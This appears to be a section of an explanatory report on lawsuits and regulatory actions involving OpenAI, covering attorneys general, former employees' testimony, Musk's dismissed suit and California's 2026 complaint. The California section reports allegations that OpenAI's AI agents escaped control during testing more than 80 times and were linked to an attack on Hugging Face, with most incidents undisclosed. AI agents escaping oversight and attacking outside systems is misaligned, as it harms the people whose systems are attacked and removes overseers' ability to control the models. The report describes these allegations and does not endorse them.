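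The San Francisco Foundation also submitted a petition to the officials, accusing OpenAI of violating its charitable status for years and saying the plan would take the violations to "an entirely new level". Musk was suing over much the same issue. OpenAI's phrase "civic leaders" fits charities like the foundation better than it fits former researchers.

Some of the later conditions have a clearer source. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) summarised the September letter, in which the attorneys general called the recent deaths of young chatbot users "unacceptable". Seven weeks later, OpenAI promised the attorneys general it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

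Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum mentions former employees. Officials rarely thank outsiders in such documents, and they may have found the former employees' testimony useful in private, so the omission is only weak evidence that the former employees had no influence. The timing of the May reversal is consistent with some influence, and the former employees took the unusual step of writing directly to the people with the power to decide. But Jennings was already pursuing the outcome they wanted, so they most likely strengthened her position a little.

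It mattered more that the twelve had left OpenAI than how they had left, because current employees would have found it much harder to sign. Some had resigned in protest and others had not, but anyone who had heard OpenAI's promises about nonprofit control could give the same evidence.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier one in state court. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using charitable donations for other purposes. He also claimed they had enriched themselves unjustly. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

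According to Michigan Public (2026), a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. That would have gone further than any former employee's request to the attorneys general.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

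The verdict does not establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jurors answered only the first question on their form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explained. That question was when Musk should have known about the conduct he was complaining of, and former employees' views of that conduct had little bearing on it. OpenAI had also long since dropped the plan that the twelve former employees opposed in their brief.

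Former staff testified, including Ilya Sutskever, who criticised Altman's conduct, but his evidence could not affect a verdict about a deadline. The case had more effect on what the public knows. Without it, Sutskever's memo might have stayed private, and Kolter might never have disclosed the committee's two requests for delay.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it was watching them. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

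Bonta is making one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. Governments have brought public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids. Here the shared interest is in computer systems that OpenAI's agents might attack.

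The most damaging allegation is about disclosure. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and Bonta says he cannot find out because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

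He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, which could make the penalties enormous. He also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. An order dictating how OpenAI contains its agents could matter more than the money.

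OpenAI said publicly that it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. The new safeguards are relevant to whether the public still needs a court order, but they do not refute the claim that OpenAI had misled people before the breach.

### Whether the lawsuit draws on people who left

In the complaint's introduction, Bonta quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The quotation matches a sentence in Christiano's September statement word for word, so he is probably one of the people Bonta means. If so, California is quoting a director of the OpenAI Foundation in a lawsuit against that foundation. Christiano was writing about the whole industry and had not resigned in protest, so the quotation is weak evidence that protest resignations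 led to the case.

In the complaint, Bonta also blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Leike and David Robinson had said much the same, but Bonta names neither man in his opening paragraphs and relies there mainly on the breach and on what OpenAI told his investigators.

Bonta announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, three days before Robinson's essay appeared, so Robinson's resignation did not start it. In August, several attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach and protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Robinson helped to write one of the most important of these and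 might still become useful if the case goes to trial.

Florida's Attorney General used insiders' warnings more directly in a suit filed in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI and Altman had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A private plaintiff also sued them that month. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

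Insiders' warnings could help a plaintiff like Lines, because a negligence case often depends on whether the company knew, or should have known, about a danger. When a senior employee resigns and publishes his reasons, the company has a harder time claiming it didn't know. But Leike, for example, complained about priorities and computing power for research on future AI. To win damages over a chatbot, a plaintiff would still have to connect that complaint to a particular defect and injury.
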